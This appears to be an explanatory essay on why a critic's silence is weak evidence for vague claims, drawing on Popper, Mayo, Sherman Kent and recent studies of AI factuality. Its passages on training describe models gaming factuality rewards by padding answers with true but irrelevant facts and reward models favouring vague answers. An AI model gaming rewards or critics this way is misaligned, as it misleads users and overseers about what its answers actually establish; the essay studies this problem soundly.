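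For most of LMCA, neither an experiment nor a larger number of raters could establish whether an objection is good. No experiment can test the comparison with the man who lost his legs, for example, and more raters would show what people find convincing but not whether they are right. More varied raters would still help, because they could show whether the agreement extends beyond one small group. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have disagreed more about intuitions and conclusions.

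## When no objection is found because the claim is vague

A judge can rate an objection only if a critic has raised one. A claim may draw none because it is sound, because the critic missed the flaw, or because the claim says too little to be wrong. (A long argument can also escape because neither side can locate its false step, as with the obfuscated arguments in debate.) Here are two ways to end the screening paragraph:

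> Someone who tests positive has about a 90 percent chance of being ill.

> A positive result can be an important sign of illness, though what it means depends on the person.

Counting the people shows that the first sentence is false, because only 9 of the 108 people who test positive have the disease. The second would be true whether the chance were 8, 50 or 90 percent, so it rules out little more than the possibility that the test has nothing to do with the disease. A critic would probably let it pass, but a worried patient could take it to mean that she is probably ill.

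A claim is more specific when it rules out more possibilities. A vague claim rules out few, so a critic can find little to object to.

### What passing a test is worth

In *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from its imitations, Karl Popper (1957) argued that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. If the stars had appeared in their usual places, the theory would have been wrong.

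Popper's contrasting example was the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. On this theory, a man who drowns a child may need to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save one may need to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. The theory fits both men equally well, so neither case is evidence for it. Popper called it a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail. He thought much of what Adler said was probably important and didn't conclude that Adler was wrong, but he objected to counting such cases as confirmations.

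The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) states a general version of this idea as the severity requirement: there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found a flaw if there were one. This applies directly to a critic that reports nothing. Mayo (2004) explains that when a test detects no error, the error is probably absent if the test would very probably have detected it had it been present.

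A critic's silence about a precise claim is therefore stronger evidence that the claim is correct when the critic has a higher detection rate. Silence about the vague sentence on the screening test is almost no evidence, because the critic would have stayed silent whatever the true chance of illness was.

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) also distinguishes well-tested claims from highly probable ones. "Alan Turing was born in England" is more likely to be true than "Alan Turing was born in London", since everyone born in London was born in England. Making a claim less specific can only raise its chance of being true, even if nobody has tested it.

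### A phrase that hid a disagreement

In March 1951, a US intelligence report concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

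Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording. The lowest odds anyone gave were 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20. They had reviewed the text together without noticing that they disagreed about its main conclusion.

No invasion came, which had an 80 percent chance on the lowest reading of the report and 20 percent on the highest, so the outcome fits the lowest reading four times as well. But nobody could tell how far it counted against the report, because its wording left open which reading was right.

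### What silence shows, in numbers

Suppose a critic reviews every claim in a hypothetical collection of drafts. Of these claims, 30 percent are precise and sound, 30 percent are precise and flawed, and 40 percent are vague.

| Kind of claim | Of 1,000 claims | Chance of drawing no objection | Claims without an objection | Share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and sound | 300 | 90% | 270 | 39.6% |
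| Precise and flawed | 300 | 20% | 60 | 8.8% |
| Vague | 400 | 88% | 352 | 51.6% |

If *p* is the share of claims of one kind and *q* is their chance of drawing no objection, then the share of that kind among the claims without an objection is

*pq* / (sum of *pq* over all kinds).

The critic catches 80 percent of the flaws, and a precise, sound claim is 4.5 times as likely to pass without objection as a precise, flawed one. But vague claims pass almost as often as precise, sound ones (88 percent of the time against 90). As a result, precise, sound claims rise from 30 percent of all claims to about 40 percent of those that pass, while vague claims rise from 40 percent to about 52 percent.

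A reader who already knows that a claim is precise can learn much more from the same critic. Half of the 600 precise claims are sound, compared with 82 percent of the 330 that draw no objection.

Making a critic object to vagueness helps much more than making it find more flaws, which doesn't solve the problem. The table breaks down the claims that would receive no objection.

| Critic | Precise and sound | Precise and flawed | Vague |
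|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 39.6% | 8.8% | 51.6% |
| Catches 95 percent of flaws instead of 80 | 42.4% | 2.4% | 55.3% |
| Objects to 80 percent of vague claims instead of 12 | 65.9% | 14.6% | 19.5% |

In the last row, the flawed share is higher only because fewer vague claims remain. The critic still misses the same 60 flaws.

These numbers also give a writer a reason to be vague. A precise claim with probability *s* of being sound draws no objection with probability 0.2 + 0.7*s*, while a vague claim draws none 88 percent of the time. A writer who only wants to avoid objections should therefore be precise only when she is more than 97 percent sure that the precise claim is sound.

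### Scoring higher by claiming less

Several research groups have made models' answers less specific to make them more accurate. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A less specific claim allows more worlds, and a refusal to answer allows all of them.

The researchers had Llama 3 8B answer each question 100 times, and GPT-4o grouped the answers that meant the same thing. GPT-4o then started from the most common answer, added the groups closest to it in meaning, and wrote a claim that covered all the groups it had selected. If most answers put Brexit in 2020 and a few in 2019, the claim might cover both years. The researchers used half the questions to find how many of the 100 answers a claim had to cover to reach a chosen accuracy, and checked the result on the other half.

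On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, accuracy rose as the claims became less specific, and it met the chosen targets on the second half of the questions. The paper reports that the small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which had scored 38.2 percent. The small model improved by claiming less, without learning any new facts, and the researchers had changed the grading so that it didn't penalize answers for being less specific than the answer key.

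The researchers also trained a model to rewrite claims to a requested level of confidence. When asked for high confidence, it left the founding date of the United States unchanged, but it turned "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into a statement that he was born on a day that isn't a typical or common birthdate. A fact-checker would struggle to object to that, and a reader learns almost nothing from it. When the researchers asked a model without this training to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

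### Measuring how much a claim rules out

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure what is lost in such rewriting. Their method, Selective Abstraction, splits a long answer into single claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For a doubtful claim, the model writes less and less specific versions, then keeps the most specific one that reaches a set level of confidence. If none does, it drops the claim.

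To measure the information in a claim, they ask how many things of the same kind fit it. If *N* is the number of people in a database and *n* is the number who fit the claim, then

information = 1 − log *n* / log *N*.

The database Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Alan Turing was born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "Alan Turing was born in England" scores 0.28, and "Alan Turing is a person" scores 0. The score is close to a numerical version of Popper's idea of how much a theory forbids, but it only works for claims whose alternatives someone can count.

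Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on questions about a wider range of subjects. They combined the error rates at every level of retained information into one score, where lower is better. For GPT-5.2's biographies, Selective Abstraction scored 35.6 percent lower than deleting doubtful claims. The average improvement across the five models was 20.7 percent for biographies and 13.2 percent for the other questions. In a separate comparison, people and model judges generally preferred the less specific answers to the originals, so losing detail didn't usually make them less useful.

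In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions. A scoring program estimated how well the evidence supported each of 11,705 claims, and a selector then kept the claim, replaced it with a less precise version or left it out. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of simpler policies.

| Policy for doubtful claims | Claims remaining | Supported by the evidence | Specificity kept |
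|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 11,705 | 92.30 | 100 |
| Withhold the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.25 | 62.92 |
| Delete them | 10,823 | 98.77 | 92.46 |
| Make them coarser or delete them | 11,085 | 98.65 | 93.81 |

Deletion alone raised accuracy slightly more than the full method did. Judging by the paper's figures, the method made only about 260 claims coarser and removed 620. The coarser wording saved those 260 from deletion with almost no loss of accuracy.

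The last column is easier to inflate with vague claims than the measure used by Goren and colleagues, because it counts every coarser claim as 60 percent as specific as the original, however vague the new version is. A system that replaced all 11,705 claims with true platitudes would score 100 percent for support and still appear to have kept 60 percent of the specificity.

Huang and colleagues warn that someone could use such methods to make a weak system look trustworthy through vagueness alone, and they ask researchers to report specificity alongside accuracy. The warning also applies to critics, because a draft that draws few objections per page may make few claims that anyone could check.

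### When training rewards vagueness

A model can also learn to say less because doing so increases its reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers. Software split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. The researchers compared several rewards, and GPT-4o judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

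| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, plus a bonus for the number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share of claims supported, plus a bonus for a better answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The answers in the third row scored best for accuracy and detail but were the worst answers. The model had added true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A critic looking for false statements would have found nothing wrong with the list.

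Counting supported claims therefore doesn't prevent this kind of evasion. A reward for relevance prevented it, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower than in the second row. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a simpler form of the problem, in which a model avoided errors by giving answers that were too short or uninformative.

Reward models can also favour vagueness directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in how vague they were. In one example, they compare "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" with a sentence saying that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

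Four reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61 percent of the time on 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. Their choices differed from those of the majority of three human experts in more than half of the cases. The experts were the researchers, who knew what the study was about, so their verdicts may overstate the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that reward models learn this preference because vague statements are harder to prove false and so attract fewer penalties in the training data.

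### Hedged answers

Hedging is different from vagueness. "I think Geronimo was an Apache" is hedged but specific, while "Geronimo belonged to a people of the American Southwest" is less specific but not hedged. If models hedged mainly when they were likely to be wrong, a critic could use the hedges to decide which claims to check.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, reported that this is barely the case. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each with and without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters marked each answer as right or wrong and noted whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

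Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 percent, but 75.3 percent of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 would mean the wording gave no information. The paper's figures imply that the models gave about 1,170 answers, of which about 200 were hedged. Discarding every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from about 44 to 40 percent.

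The models also often didn't say when they were guessing. When the key detail was missing, they asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for complete questions. But they hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 percent to complete ones, a difference that could be chance. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length.

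Training may also encourage hedges that have little to do with doubt. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used dataset in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated answers about images. In pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. *The Polite Liar* argued that human raters tend to reward confidence instead, so whether training encourages or discourages hedging may depend on who rates the answers.

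### When imprecision is right

A less specific claim is often the honest one. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the evidence supports a draft's claim that an agreement was signed in Geneva, but not the year the draft gives. Leaving out the year removes the unsupported detail and keeps the rest.

Kent also defended some imprecision. He imagined an officer who, describing aerial photographs of a new airfield, can state the runway's length as a fact and say that the airfield is "almost certainly" military. The officer may have no basis for giving odds that the other country will extend the runway, because its leaders may not have decided. In that case, Kent thought the officer should say only that an extension is "possible". He objected to phrases such as "serious possibility", which imply odds without stating them.

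Kent proposed fixed meanings for probability words in cases where analysts could estimate the odds. "Probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take about 6. He first tried eleven levels but gave them up because the evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted the idea. Their best argument was that many readers would ignore the definitions.

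Kent's "probable" is imprecise, but it still rules something out. A range can do the same in the screening paragraph. Suppose the writer knows only that the test detects between 80 and 95 percent of ill people and wrongly flags between 5 and 15 percent of healthy ones. If one person in a hundred has the disease, the chance of being ill after a positive result is between about 5 and 16 percent. That range is as precise as the evidence allows, and a critic could refute it. The patient can also learn from it that she is probably healthy, which she can't learn from the vague sentence.

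A good critic can therefore object that a claim is vague when the evidence supports a more specific one. The clarity rating used for philosophical objections treats vagueness as a fault. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues had three professional copy-editors mark weaknesses in news articles and short answers. One category, passages with little content for their length, covers vagueness. The editors agreed on it more than on most other faults, scoring 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, though a second measure gave only 0.17. Capable reasoning models did not reliably identify low-quality text.

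Training can improve a model's judgment of vagueness. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on 1,000 pairs with the vaguer answer labeled as worse, the models chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with the experts fell by about 23 points. But a reward model only gives a score, and the study did not train a critic to supply the specific claim missing from a vague sentence.

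A critic that objects to every "may" and "about" goes too far, because a writer can satisfy it by inventing a figure, and a draft with false precision is worse than the vague one it replaced.

### Tests to run before trusting silence

Four tests can help a reader decide whether a lack of objections means anything. The table applies them to the two sentences about the screening result.

| Test | "About a 90 percent chance of being ill" | "An important sign of illness, though what it means depends on the person" | Status |
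|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what would make the claim false | A count showing that few positives are real | Hardly anything | Reasoned; a related measure has been tried on factual claims |
| Have two readers restate it separately | Both write 90 percent | One might write 10 percent and the other 70 | Evidence that readers differ; not tested as a check on AI text |
| Attack the sharpest version | The sentence is already sharp | "Most people who test positive are ill" is false | Reasoned only |
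| Plant errors in similar text | Shows how often the critic catches a wrong figure | Shows whether the critic notices when the meaning changes | Tested on precise errors; only reasoned for vague claims |

The first test follows from Popper. Before looking for objections, the reader writes down an observation or calculation that would refute the claim. If she can't think of one, she shouldn't count a lack of objections in the claim's favour. The information score used by Goren and colleagues partially automates this test, and they found reasonable support for it in comparisons with web research and human judgment. The score wouldn't help with a philosophical argument, where there is nothing to count.

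For the second test, each reader writes a restatement without seeing the other's. Kent discovered the disagreement on his board only by asking the members what they had meant. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some similar expressions but much disagreement on others. So the test should reveal some ambiguities, but matching restatements don't prove that a sentence is clear, because two copies of one model may fill the same gap with the same guess.

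In the third test, the critic replaces the vague sentence with the strongest claim a reader could reasonably take from it, and attacks that claim. If the attack succeeds, the writer has to defend the strong claim or say which weaker one she meant. She should choose before she sees the objection, since Popper warned that people can rescue almost any theory by reinterpreting it afterwards. The critic also has to check that the writer could have meant the strong claim. Otherwise it may refute something nobody claimed, much as Aletheia correctly answered loosely worded Erdős problems in a sense Erdős hadn't intended.

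The fourth test, which measures the critic, works for precise mistakes, as the earlier experiments with planted errors show. Suppose the critic catches 16 of 20 errors planted in text of the same kind. Its true detection rate could be from about 56 to 94 percent. With the other invented figures from above, a precise claim that draws no objection would have a 67 to 94 percent chance of being sound. The real chance may be lower, because planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones.

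When a claim is vague, the organiser can plant its opposite instead of a wrong figure. The second sentence about the screening test might become "A positive result is often less important than it seems, though what it means depends on the person." If the critic accepts both versions, its failure to object to the original is not evidence of which one is right.
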